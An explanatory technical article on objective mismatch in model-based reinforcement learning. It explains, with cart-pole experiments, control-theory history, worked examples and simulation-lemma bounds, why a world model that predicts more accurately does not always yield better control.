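# Objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning: why better prediction does not always give better control

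## What is a world model, and what does "objective mismatch" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to, and uses those predictions to decide what to do. Engineers usually train the world model to predict as accurately as possible, assuming that a more accurate model will lead to better decisions. In experiments since 2020, this assumption has often failed. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem "objective mismatch" because the model is trained for accurate prediction but then used to obtain reward.

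### Agents, rewards and policies

In the cart-pole, a standard test task, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state is a list of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An action is the force on the cart during one short time step. After each step the environment, here a physics simulator, returns the next state and a reward, which is highest when the pole stands upright with the cart near the middle of the track.

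The return is the total reward over an episode, which lasts 200 steps in the version Lambert and colleagues used. Later rewards often count for a little less. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. A crude example is "push towards the side the pole is leaning to". The agent tries to find a policy with a high expected return.

Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of:

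- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $M(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The four cart-pole numbers satisfy this, but position and angle alone would not, because they can be the same for a pole that is falling and one that is swinging back up.

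The agent does not know $M$. A model-free method learns a policy, or estimates of how good each state is, directly from experience. A model-based method learns an approximation of $M$, called the world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term also applied to video generators, learned simulators and networks that predict observations and actions together. For control, it is more useful to define a world model, also called a dynamics model, narrowly, as a learned function that predicts what follows an action in a given situation. This is close to the definition in the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), which excludes models that merely generate plausible video.

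### How the model learns

The agent acts for a while, at first more or less at random, and records transitions $(s, a, s')$: where the cart and pole were, how hard the push was, and where they were a fiftieth of a second later. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ then learns to reproduce the recorded outcomes. The simplest way to fit it is to minimise the squared error between the predicted next state $f_\theta(s,a)$ and the real one:

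$$\min_\theta \sum_{n} \lVert s'_n - f_\theta(s_n,a_n)\rVert^2$$

The alternative is a network that outputs a probability distribution over next states. Training then maximises the likelihood, the probability that the network assigned to what actually happened. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used a network that outputs a Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that both depend on the state and action. Maximising its likelihood amounts to minimising, over all the records, the sum of

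$$(\mu - s')^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu - s') + \log\det\Sigma$$

The left-hand term measures each error relative to the predicted spread, so the same error adds less to the loss where the network predicted a wide range of outcomes. The $\log\det$ term grows with the spread, which stops the network from predicting a wide range everywhere. If the variance is fixed at one, the loss reduces to the squared error, up to constants.

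Neither formula contains the reward, so both penalize a given error in the pole's angle equally whether the pole is about to fall or is hanging straight down, a position a competent agent would leave at once.

### Two ways to use a model

A planner tries out action sequences inside the world model and acts on the one that scores best. To score a sequence it needs a rollout: the model predicts the next state, takes its own prediction as the next input, and so on to the end of the sequence. Since it cannot try every sequence, many planners use the cross-entropy method, which narrows a random search in rounds. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built an agent of this kind, PlaNet, which controls a cart-pole and five other simulated bodies from camera images. Each time it has to act, it goes through these steps:

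1. Start with a broad Gaussian distribution over sequences of 12 actions, centred on zero.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences from it, roll each one out in the model, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals and refit the Gaussian to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten rounds are complete.
5. Execute the first action of the average sequence, throw the rest away, look at the new image, and start again from step 1.

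PlaNet therefore predicts 10,000 possible futures for every action it takes. On the cart-pole task, it holds each action for eight simulator steps, so a plan of twelve actions reaches 96 steps ahead. Control engineers call the replanning in step 5 model predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction because each new observation corrects the starting point.

A planner can choose badly even with a perfect model, as a small example in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows. Going up leads to one of two places with equal probability. The right next move is up in one place and down in the other, and it gives a reward of 30. A plan fixed in advance is right half the time, for an expected reward of 15, so the planner goes down instead, for a certain 20. An agent that took into account that it could see where it was before its second move would go up and get 30.

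Searching at every step is also slow. The other main use of a world model moves the work to an earlier stage: the agent practises inside the model, and what it keeps is a policy that can act at once. The policy runs in imagined rollouts, and training makes actions that turned out well more probable. Here a difficulty arises, because a rollout has to stop somewhere and the reward may come later. Agents handle this with a value function, $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. A companion function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return after taking action $a$ first. For the best possible policy the two satisfy the Bellman equations:

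$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

A Bellman update applies these equations by replacing the old estimate of a state's value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If a step earns a reward of 1, the next state has an estimated value of 60 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. In a model-based agent, the model predicts the next state. If it wrongly predicts that a toppling pole will recover, the update gives the toppling state too high a value, and later updates spread the error to the states that lead there.

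Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a recent agent, Dreamer 4, this way in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They first trained a large world model on recorded Minecraft video, only some of which needed to include the players' actions. They then added outputs for reward and policy, and finally improved the policy using only imagined rollouts, with a value function to estimate rewards beyond the end of each rollout. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to do it purely from recorded data.

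### The two objectives

Planning makes the mismatch easiest to write down. Lambert and colleagues set the two optimisation problems side by side:

$$\text{Training:}\quad \max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

$$\text{Control:}\quad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)\right]$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ without using the reward $r$. Control uses the reward to search over actions while holding $\theta$ fixed. The agent alternates between the two, and control influences training only through the new data that the agent's behaviour produces. Objective mismatch refers to this arrangement and its consequence, that improving the training objective need not improve the control objective. Experiments are needed to determine how often improving one fails to improve the other, and the 2020 tests found such failures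 even on the cart-pole.

Murphy describes how the mismatch can arise with images. A model too small to represent everything may minimize its prediction error by getting the background right, because the background fills most of the pixels. The small moving object that the agent has to control contributes little to the error. The model's inputs also differ between training and use. *Mismatched No More* (2021) points out that a typical model trains on transitions sampled from the real environment, but the agent samples from the model itself, so after one step of a rollout the model's inputs are its own outputs.

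### Why accuracy looked like enough

The two objectives would agree if the model were perfect, because planning in it would be the same as planning in the real environment. Hafner and colleagues note in the PlaNet paper that perfect one-step predictions would also give perfect predictions many steps ahead. For imperfect models, a classical result called the simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's estimated return by the error of the model. Wei and colleagues argue from Bayesian statistics that recorded one-step transitions contain all the information the model and the policy need, so learning from them is optimal in theory. However, this requires the agent to track its uncertainty about the model's parameters and account for it when planning, which is generally intractable.

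The approach also had practical advantages. Fitting a predictor to recorded data is ordinary supervised learning, the best-understood part of machine learning. A model that doesn't depend on the reward can also be reused when the task changes, which Chua and colleagues named as a main appeal of the approach.

Control engineers were fitting models to machines before reinforcement learning existed, a practice they call system identification. In the textbook case, which Zhu describes, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$ plus noise, and least squares estimates the matrices $A$ and $B$ from recorded motion. A cart-pole nearly fits this form when the pole is close to upright, and its two matrices have twenty entries in total. A modest amount of data is enough to estimate them well, and the engineer can then design a controller for any task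 near upright.

Lambert and colleagues trace the mismatch to assumptions inherited from system identification. That method rests on the assumptions that the engineer has designed trajectories to cover the whole space of states and actions, that data are practically unlimited, and that the resulting model is valid everywhere. Model-based reinforcement learning is used largely because it can learn from little data. Chua and colleagues' agent, for example, matched a strong model-free method in fewer than 100 trials on each of four tasks. The agent also collects its data while pursuing a task, so the data cluster along the paths that lead to the goal. A neural network trained on these data is accurate near those paths and extrapolates elsewhere.

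Full coverage is feasible only in toy problems. For the cart-pole, Lambert and colleagues covered the four state variables and one action with an even grid of 16,807 points, using seven values per dimension. Their other test system, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, has about two dozen dimensions, and the same grid would need more than $10^{19}$ points, so they used 200,000 random samples instead. Gaps in coverage can also go unnoticed for a long time, because researchers seldom test a learned model outside the task that produced its data.

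### Pure world models and two questions

One response to the mismatch is to include reward in the model's training signal. The opposite response is to exclude reward on principle and make the model as general as possible. A pure world model learns only to predict, with no reward or goal in its training signal.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a world model trained on recorded images and actions, without reward labels. One network turns each image into a vector, and another predicts the vector that a sequence of actions will lead to. The agent receives its goal only when it has to act, as an image of the desired outcome. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted end point is close to the vector for that image. By contrast, the model in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns to predict rewards, values and good moves, and is not trained to predict what the board or screen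 will look like.

Many systems fall in between. Dreamer 4's model is pure during its first stage of training, but reward and policy losses later update the same network. The model of Chua and colleagues meets the definition, but the agent collected its training data while pursuing one task, so the task still determined which transitions the model could learn from.

The argument that a capable agent needs a pure world model rests on flexibility. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) notes that models shaped by a single reward adapt poorly when the objective changes. It also cites experiments from 1930 in which rats explored a maze without any reward and then, as soon as one appeared, behaved as if they had a full map. The argument against is objective mismatch, because a model that has to predict everything may use its limited capacity on things that no decision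 depends on.

The other question is whether a capable agent ends up with such a model even if nobody trains one. Zhu suggests that choosing actions well may require a policy to capture parts of the environment's dynamics implicitly. If so, an agent might not need a separately trained model, because learning to act would already have given it much of the same knowledge.

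## What did the first direct tests find?

By the late 1980s, before the term "objective mismatch" existed, control engineers were arguing that a tiny modelling error can ruin a controller and that a huge one can be harmless. In 2013 a robotics group showed that the world model with the lowest prediction error can produce a bad policy. Lambert and colleagues later tested the link between model accuracy and reward on thousands of neural networks.

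### Identification for control

Skelton, in *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models*, a progress report to NASA, made the argument with very small systems. In one example, a machine's output $y$ responds to an input $u$ according to $dy/dt = -y + u$, but an engineer models it as $dy/dt = u$. Under a constant input of 1, the real output levels off at 1 while the model's grows forever, so the model is useless for prediction. A feedback controller then sets the input to $K(r-y)$, which pushes the output towards a target $r$ with a strength $K$, called the gain. With a target of 1 and a gain of 100, the real output settles at 0.99 and the model's at 1, at almost the same speed. The missing $-y$ term has little effect because the controller responds to $y$ 100 times as strongly.

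The reverse case, in which a model predicts well but leads to bad control, is more worrying. Suppose the real machine also has two fast lags that the model omits, perhaps in a sensor and a motor, each with a time constant of 0.01. Under a constant input of 1, the predicted output stays within 0.02 of the real output. But if the engineer raises the gain above about 204, the real machine breaks into growing oscillations, while the model still predicts a smooth, rapid approach to the target. However short the lags are, a high enough gain will cause these oscillations.

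Skelton also gave three models that respond quite differently to the same impulse, and showed that a standard optimal-control method produces exactly the same controller from each. Skelton concluded that nobody can judge a model apart from its controller, because the controller determines the inputs and the inputs determine which errors matter.

Around 1990 this line of thought grew into a field called identification for control. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, cites an estimate that the field produced about 1,500 papers in its first dozen years. Its premise was that an exact model is best for every purpose, but the quality of an approximate model depends on its use, so engineers should try to make the model accurate in the respects that matter for control.

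This changed how engineers collected data. The new theory favoured leaving a controller on during experiments, because the machine then operates under conditions closer to those the next controller will create. Many engineers had believed they should disconnect it first. Gevers describes a simulation in which the goal was to find the highest gain that would keep a system stable with 95% confidence. The true limit was 2.2. Using 1,000 measurements, the average estimate over 100 runs was 1.36 without feedback and 2.04 with it. The model had the right form in both cases and the system's output varied by the same amount, so the improvement came from how the data were distributed.

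Ideally the data would come from the new controller, but it does not exist yet, so engineers work in rounds. They fit a model, design a controller, run it, and refit the model to the new data. Model-based reinforcement learning uses the same loop. Gevers reports that the rounds do not reliably converge on the best available controller. The process industries still adopted this method quickly, and most of the improvement usually came from the first refit with the controller running.

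### When no setting of the model is right

Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) brought the problem into reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, they studied agents whose models are too simple to match the true dynamics with any parameter values. Their cart-pole model had three adjustable parameters: the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length. The simulator added a wind that pushed a leaning pole further down, an effect the model had no term for.

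An episode lasted up to 500 steps, and each step earned at most 1 point. With a moderate wind, planning with the true dynamics earned about 447 points. Fitting the simple model's three parameters by maximum likelihood gave a score of about 171, whether the training data contained 50 episodes or 20,000. Other values of the same parameters gave 387. The simple model could therefore support a good policy, but more data did not help maximum likelihood find the right values.

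To find the better values, Joseph and colleagues replaced likelihood with an estimate of return, an early form of decision-aware training. Their algorithm computed the best policy for a candidate model and stitched together recorded transitions to estimate how that policy would do in reality. It then adjusted each model parameter in whichever direction raised the estimate. Maximum likelihood did work with a far more flexible model, a large table of transition probabilities, when there was enough data. The table earned a return of 248 after 20,000 episodes and needed about 50,000 to match the true dynamics.

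Irrelevant data could harm control as much as wind did. In the mountain-car task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers added a neighbouring valley with different dynamics, which a good policy never enters, and included data from it. The model had to fit both valleys with a single pair of parameters, and with the most likely pair, the car never reached its goal. When they deleted that valley's data, maximum likelihood did as well as the true dynamics. However, deleting the data stopped working once the slope also had a large enough rock, which the model could not represent either.

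Their last test used real hardware, a flat plate hinged at its rear edge in a channel of flowing water that pushes it downstream. The training data were 45 minutes of recordings from poor controllers. The maximum-likelihood model kept the plate upright for less than a second on average. The model chosen for its estimated return kept it upright for the full ten seconds in all ten trials.

These models had two or three parameters. A neural network has hundreds of thousands and can closely represent a cart-pole's motion, so it was reasonable to hope that better models would eliminate the problem.

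### Likelihood and reward in 3,400 models

Lambert and colleagues tested that hope with PETS, the agent that Chua and colleagues had introduced in 2018. They trained 1,000 models for the cart-pole and 2,400 for the half-cheetah, the simulated running robot. For each model they measured the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood that the model assigned to recorded transitions. They used three kinds of recordings:

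- Expert data came from runs close to the best possible, with a reward above 179 on the cart-pole, where the maximum is about 180, and above 10,000 on the half-cheetah.
- On-policy data came from PETS itself, at the end of a trial that solved the task.
- Whole-space data covered all states and actions, as an even grid for the cart-pole and as random samples for the half-cheetah.

If higher likelihood always meant higher reward, in strict proportion, the correlation between them would be 1. The researchers found these values:

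| Data used to measure likelihood | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On the cart-pole, models that were more accurate on expert data clearly tended to achieve higher reward. The trend weakened with on-policy data and disappeared with grid data. Lambert and colleagues describe this weakening as the general pattern, but the half-cheetah is an exception, with its lowest correlation on expert data. On that data, the half-cheetah models fall into two clusters, which the researchers connect to early trials in which the robot failed and could not recover.

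The near-zero correlations on whole-space data are the least surprising, because much of the grid consists of states that PETS seldom visits, and accuracy there has little effect on reward. The on-policy correlations matter more because they cover states the agent does visit. If they are ordinary linear correlations, likelihood accounts for about 12% of the variation in reward on the cart-pole and 21% on the half-cheetah.

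Some of the shortfall in correlation comes from a ceiling on reward, which does not make any agent perform worse. Reward on the cart-pole cannot rise much above 180, so once a model is good enough, making it more accurate does not increase reward. In one PETS run, the reward reached its maximum well before the likelihood stopped improving.

The way the researchers measured accuracy also affected the correlation. They had scored the models on shuffled batches of single transitions, where one outlier can dominate the result, but a planner compares whole trajectories. When they scored the models on unbroken stretches of trajectory, the half-cheetah correlation rose to 0.63, from a baseline reported as 0.46 in the main results and 0.49 in the appendix. Larger shuffled batches alone raised it to 0.54, so keeping the transitions in order accounted for part of the increase. On the cart-pole, the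 correlation barely changed, rising from 0.34 to 0.36.

### Reward and loss during training

A correlation across many models does not show what happens as a single model trains. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), engineers usually measure the loss on held-out data, called the validation loss, and keep the version of the model with the lowest. Lambert and colleagues tested whether that version was also the best for control. They trained cart-pole networks on the even grid, to rule out gaps in coverage as an explanation, and ran the planner with the network from each epoch. They repeated this with 50 models of each type.

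The networks that predict a probability distribution reached a high reward, but their reward then fell while their validation loss was still decreasing slowly at epoch 500. Keeping the version with the lowest loss would therefore have meant discarding a better controller. Networks that predict a single next state never reached full reward.

In the same runs, Lambert and colleagues also tracked each network's error on on-policy data, and that error began to rise before the reward fell. The networks were still improving on average over the grid while they got worse in the small part of it that the task uses. The researchers found this encouraging because it suggests that on simple tasks an engineer could catch the mismatch by validating on such data, though this requires recordings from an agent that already behaves reasonably well.

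Training on on-policy data instead had the opposite result. Error over the grid rose quickly, and the networks never learned the cart-pole's overall behaviour. This hardly matters until the task changes. The researchers tested models trained on balancing the pole at the centre of the track by giving the planner a different target position. It did well near the centre and worse further out, where there was little training data.

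When the researchers started PETS with up to 20,000 random transitions that had little to do with the task, it learned to control the cart-pole somewhat more slowly. The second valley in the mountain-car experiment had a much larger effect in the same direction.

### A model made worse on purpose

Lambert and colleagues also asked whether a model can predict well and still control badly. They took one trained cart-pole model, which earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its weights that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood it assigned to on-policy validation data. They changed only the network's last layer, which holds about 1% of its weights. Because total reward has no usable gradient here, they used CMA-ES, which tries random variations and shifts the search towards those that score best. A large penalty ruled out variations that lowered the likelihood.

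The search cut the reward from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the planner chose similar actions with the altered and original models, except around step 25, where a slight change in the model's predictions led to a very different action.

This proves that some settings of the weights predict well but control badly, so a high likelihood on the agent's own data does not guarantee a high reward. It does not show that training tends to find these settings, because the researchers searched for one deliberately, whereas ordinary training does not push towards low reward.

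Their ordinary half-cheetah models are better evidence on that point, because the researchers had not deliberately altered them. Some of these models had similar likelihoods but led to very different rewards. The researchers compared the action sequences that the planner chose with each model, but found no clear reason for the difference.

### Weighting the loss towards the best trajectory

Lambert and colleagues then tried a simple remedy. If a network cannot be accurate everywhere, it should be accurate along the path that solves the task. They multiplied the loss $\ell$ on each training transition by a weight that shrinks with distance from an expert trajectory:

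$$\ell(\hat{y}, y)\cdot\omega(y), \qquad \omega(y) = c\,e^{-d^*(y)}$$

Here $d^*(y)$ is the distance from the transition to the nearest of the 200 points on the expert trajectory. An error at distance 1 counts 37% as much as the same error on the trajectory, and at distance 3 it counts 5% as much.

To test the weighting, the researchers sampled 25 million cart-pole transitions and drew training sets of 10 to 2,500 points from them, some close to the expert trajectory and others spread widely. The weighting raised the reward when the training set was small, but results became more variable with larger sets. Training sets that lay too close to the expert trajectory also hurt performance. The planner's search is random, so the cart drifts off the ideal path, and a model trained only on that path has no basis for predicting how to get back.

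The weights depend on the best trajectory, which the agent is still trying to find. Weighting by reward would avoid this problem, but Lambert and colleagues expected it to work badly because the model would be accurate near the goal, where rewards are high, but not in the states on the way there. They suggested estimating the trajectory and the weights together over repeated rounds, much as control engineers alternate between updating the model and the controller.

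### Limits, and what became of the claim

The 2020 experiments covered two simulated tasks and one family of agents. The per-epoch test, the altered model and the reweighting used only the cart-pole, the easier task. For simplicity, the researchers also left out how the training data change as the agent learns, which could matter a good deal. An agent using the altered model would end up in the states where its predictions fail, record what happened there and retrain, which might correct the model within a few trials. But an agent that settles into a narrow routine might never collect the data that would expose its errors.

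Later accounts have tended to overstate the result. Wei and colleagues, who include two of the 2020 paper's authors, summarise it as finding that accuracy is often not correlated with return, although four of the six correlations lie between 0.19 and 0.59. "Often only weakly correlated" would be closer. Elsewhere in their survey, they more carefully call the relationship "highly nuanced". The survey also includes 46 papers proposing remedies, which shows how quickly the idea spread.

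By 2026 researchers were applying the idea to systems very different from the cart-pole. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that ranking world models by the visual quality of their output repeats the same mistake. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) measures the mismatch in models that predict their own internal representation of an image. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) finds that agents given extra training in predicting their environment do not necessarily perform better when they predict better. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports the per-epoch pattern again in a simulated lunar landing, where return could peak and then collapse while prediction error kept falling.

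Other results do link better prediction to better control. *ε-WM* (2026) compared eleven models under the same planner on a task in which a simulated robot's joints fail, and the model with the lowest prediction error over several steps also earned the highest return.

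## How can a more accurate model choose a worse action?

A planner compares actions, so it needs a world model that ranks them correctly. A fairly accurate model can rank two actions wrongly when a much less accurate one ranks them correctly. This can happen even in a single decision, without neural networks or long rollouts.

### A bridge and a road

Suppose an agent has to cross a river. An old bridge gives a reward of 10 if it holds and −10 if it collapses, while a longer road always gives 5. The true probability of collapse is 0.3, so the bridge gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and the road is better.

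A natural measure of a model's error here is the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood that the model loses per crossing compared with the true probabilities. For a model that assigns probability $q$ to a collapse, it is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{q} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{1-q}$$

Maximum-likelihood training tries to make this number small. Two models compare as follows:

| | Collapse probability | Predicted value of the bridge | Choice | True expected reward | KL divergence |
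|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 6 | Bridge | 4 | 0.028 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0 | Road | 5 | 0.082 |

Model A has about a third of Model B's error, yet planning with it earns less reward. The bridge's predicted value is $10 - 20q$, which equals the road's 5 when $q$ is 0.25. The true $q$ and Model B's estimate are both above that threshold, so planning with Model B correctly selects the road. Model A's estimate is below it, so planning with Model A selects the bridge. If Model B were trained until it matched Model A, its prediction error would fall by about two thirds and the reward would drop from 5 to 4. With further training, the reward would recover once the estimate rose above 0.25.

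An exact model would avoid this problem, and so would any estimate within 0.05 of the true value. Model A may have missed that range because it had too little data. If the agent estimates the probability of collapse as the share of recorded crossings that ended in one, the chance of an estimate below 0.25 is 38% after 10 crossings, 11% after 100, and less than 0.1% after 1,000. Or the model may have too little capacity, which more data cannot fix, as Joseph and colleagues found with their three-parameter cart-pole model.

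### Details that no decision needs

Suppose a flickering sign stands beside the bridge, lit half the time in a complicated but learnable pattern. A model that has not learned the pattern gives "lit" a probability of 0.5 and loses $\ln 2$, about 0.69, in log-likelihood per crossing. Learning the pattern recovers all of that, while correcting Model A's collapse probability recovers only 0.028. If the model is too small to do both, maximum likelihood favours learning the pattern, because the gain in log-likelihood is about 25 times as large. But only the correction helps the agent, and it is worth 1 per crossing.

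*Segment to Focus* (2026) gives an example from simulated control tasks with an unrelated video playing in the background. The world model had no signal that the video was irrelevant, so it used capacity to track the video and reproduced it almost pixel for pixel. When the researchers restricted the loss to the part of the image that mattered for the task, the model rendered the agent's body sharply and the rest as a blur.

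Irrelevant detail can also come from the task's own state. In *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021) shrank the hidden layers of a cart-pole model to a single unit. The maximum-likelihood version used its limited capacity to predict fluctuations in the cart's velocity, and the agent's return dropped sharply. They trained another model of the same size to maximize return. It predicted a nearly constant velocity and unrealistic positions, and its squared error was higher than that of a network with random weights, but the agent using it still reached the maximum return of 500.

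Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why some prediction errors can be harmless. If the predicted next state is wrong by $\epsilon$, the Bellman update uses $V(s'+\epsilon)$ instead of $V(s')$. The update hardly changes if the value function is flat in the direction of the error. Squared error still penalises that error as much as an equally large one in any other direction.

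One set of experiments tested the role of model capacity on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the usual network for this task, which has four hidden layers of 200 units, maximum likelihood did as well as a loss weighted by the slope of the value function. With two layers of 64 units, the maximum-likelihood agent couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly, while the agent trained with the weighted loss performed almost as well as it had with the larger network. Other experiments added irrelevant numbers to the state, each changing according to complicated rules unrelated to the robot. Adding five did little harm to either method. With 15, maximum likelihood fell well behind, and with 20 neither method could balance the robot consistently.

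Maximum likelihood can miss a model that is perfect for the agent's purposes, even when a small model class contains one. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues proved this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for models that produce exactly the right Bellman updates for the policies and value functions the agent uses. In their experiments, the disadvantage of maximum likelihood was greatest when they limited the models' capacity most.

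In most of these experiments, the amount of error and its location changed together. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, separated the two by holding the total error fixed and moving it between parts of the state. Planning could succeed 97% of the time with one model and 37% with another whose total error differed by only 1%. Success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the parts of the state that affect decisions. They also found that learned models were systematically biased about rare but decisive events, the kind of error Model A makes about the bridge.

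One remedy is to remove irrelevant content before it reaches the model. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that filtering images this way matched the performance of DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, on nearly all of a set of standard control tasks and improved control when the images contained distractions. But someone or something must decide what is relevant. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of models with equal total error could reverse from one task to another, so a filter that suits one task may remove information that another needs.

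### How much accuracy guarantees a good decision?

On the bridge, an error below 0.05 could not change the decision. The simulation lemma gives a similar guarantee for long sequences of decisions by bounding the difference between a policy's true value $V$ and its value in the model, $\hat V$.

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows the reward function. The value of a state then lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, in any state and for any action. This share is the total-variation distance between the real and predicted outcomes. The lemma states that

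$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. Write the Bellman equation for the policy twice, once with the real transitions $P$ and once with the model's $\hat P$. Subtracting one from the other gives $V - \hat V = \gamma(P-\hat P)V + \gamma\hat P(V-\hat V)$.
2. The term $\gamma(P-\hat P)V$ is the damage from one wrong prediction. At worst, the misplaced share $\delta$ moves between a state worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a state worth 0, so the damage is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$.
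3. The term $\gamma\hat P(V-\hat V)$ is a discounted average of the errors at later states. If $\Delta$ is the largest error at any state, this term is at most $\gamma\Delta$.
4. Therefore $\Delta \le \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a per-step error of 0.01, the error at one step can change the value estimate by up to 0.99, and repetition over later steps multiplies this by 100, giving a bound of 99. Every value lies between 0 and 100, so even a model that guesses at random can't be off by more than 100. The lemma therefore holds but rules out almost nothing here. At a per-step error of 0.02, the bound is 198, which is more than the largest possible error.

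Even a bound low enough to rule something out doesn't show which of two models is better. Halving $\delta$ halves the bound, but each model's actual error can be anywhere below its bound, so the model with the lower bound may still have the larger error.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that part of the looseness comes from double counting. The classical proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, so after more than 100 steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead tracked the overlap, the share of probability on which the real and predicted futures still agree. Each step preserves at least $1-\delta$ of it, so after 100 steps at least $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, remains. Adding up the steps gives

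$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

In the same example, this bound is 49.75 instead of 99. The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In their case, one state actually earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, so it is worth 100. The model wrongly gives it a 1% chance per step of turning into a dead end that earns nothing, which lowers its predicted value to 50.25. If another option reliably earned 0.6 per step, worth 60, a planner using this model would choose that option and lose 40 in value.

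A 1% error per step can halve the predicted value. To guarantee a value error of at most 1 out of 100, the model would need a per-step error of about 0.01%. Lobel and Parr bound the loss from using the model to choose a policy by twice the value error, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent chooses. With a 1% error per step, that bound is 99.5 out of 100.

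Planning less far ahead makes the guarantee stronger. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tighter bound to calculate a safe horizon. Within this horizon, if one policy is better than another by more than a chosen tolerance in the model, it cannot be worse by more than that tolerance in reality. For a per-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be at most 11 steps, whereas an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of 100.

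### How errors grow in a rollout

Total variation does not account for distance. If a model predicts a single next state for the cart and misses by a millimetre, its total-variation error is 1, the same as if it had missed by a metre. For physical systems, the distance between the predicted state and the real one is a more useful measure of error.

Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and the real dynamics stretch a small difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. The error after the next step is then at most $L$ times the current error, plus $\epsilon$. After $H$ steps the total is at most

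$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially this formula and calls the effect the compounding-error problem. With $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and 20 steps, the limit is 0.05 if $L$ is 0.8, 0.2 if $L$ is 1 (where the errors add up), and 1.9 if $L$ is 1.2. A pole near upright has an $L$ above 1, because a slight lean quickly becomes a large one. The formula also assumes that $\epsilon$ holds in every state the rollout reaches, but the rollout may drift into states unlike the training data, where each new error is larger.

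A model with lower one-step error can also do worse because of how its errors compound over a rollout. Suppose a system has $L$ = 1 and a model of it is off by 0.01 at each step in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so after 100 steps the model is typically off by about 0.1. A second model has a smaller error of 0.008 per step, but always in the same direction, so after 100 steps it is off by 0.8.

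*SmallWorlds* (2025) found a similar reversal among several learned models. One had relatively low error over short stretches, but its error grew exponentially in long rollouts, while the others' errors grew less. On a task with a spinning object, error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

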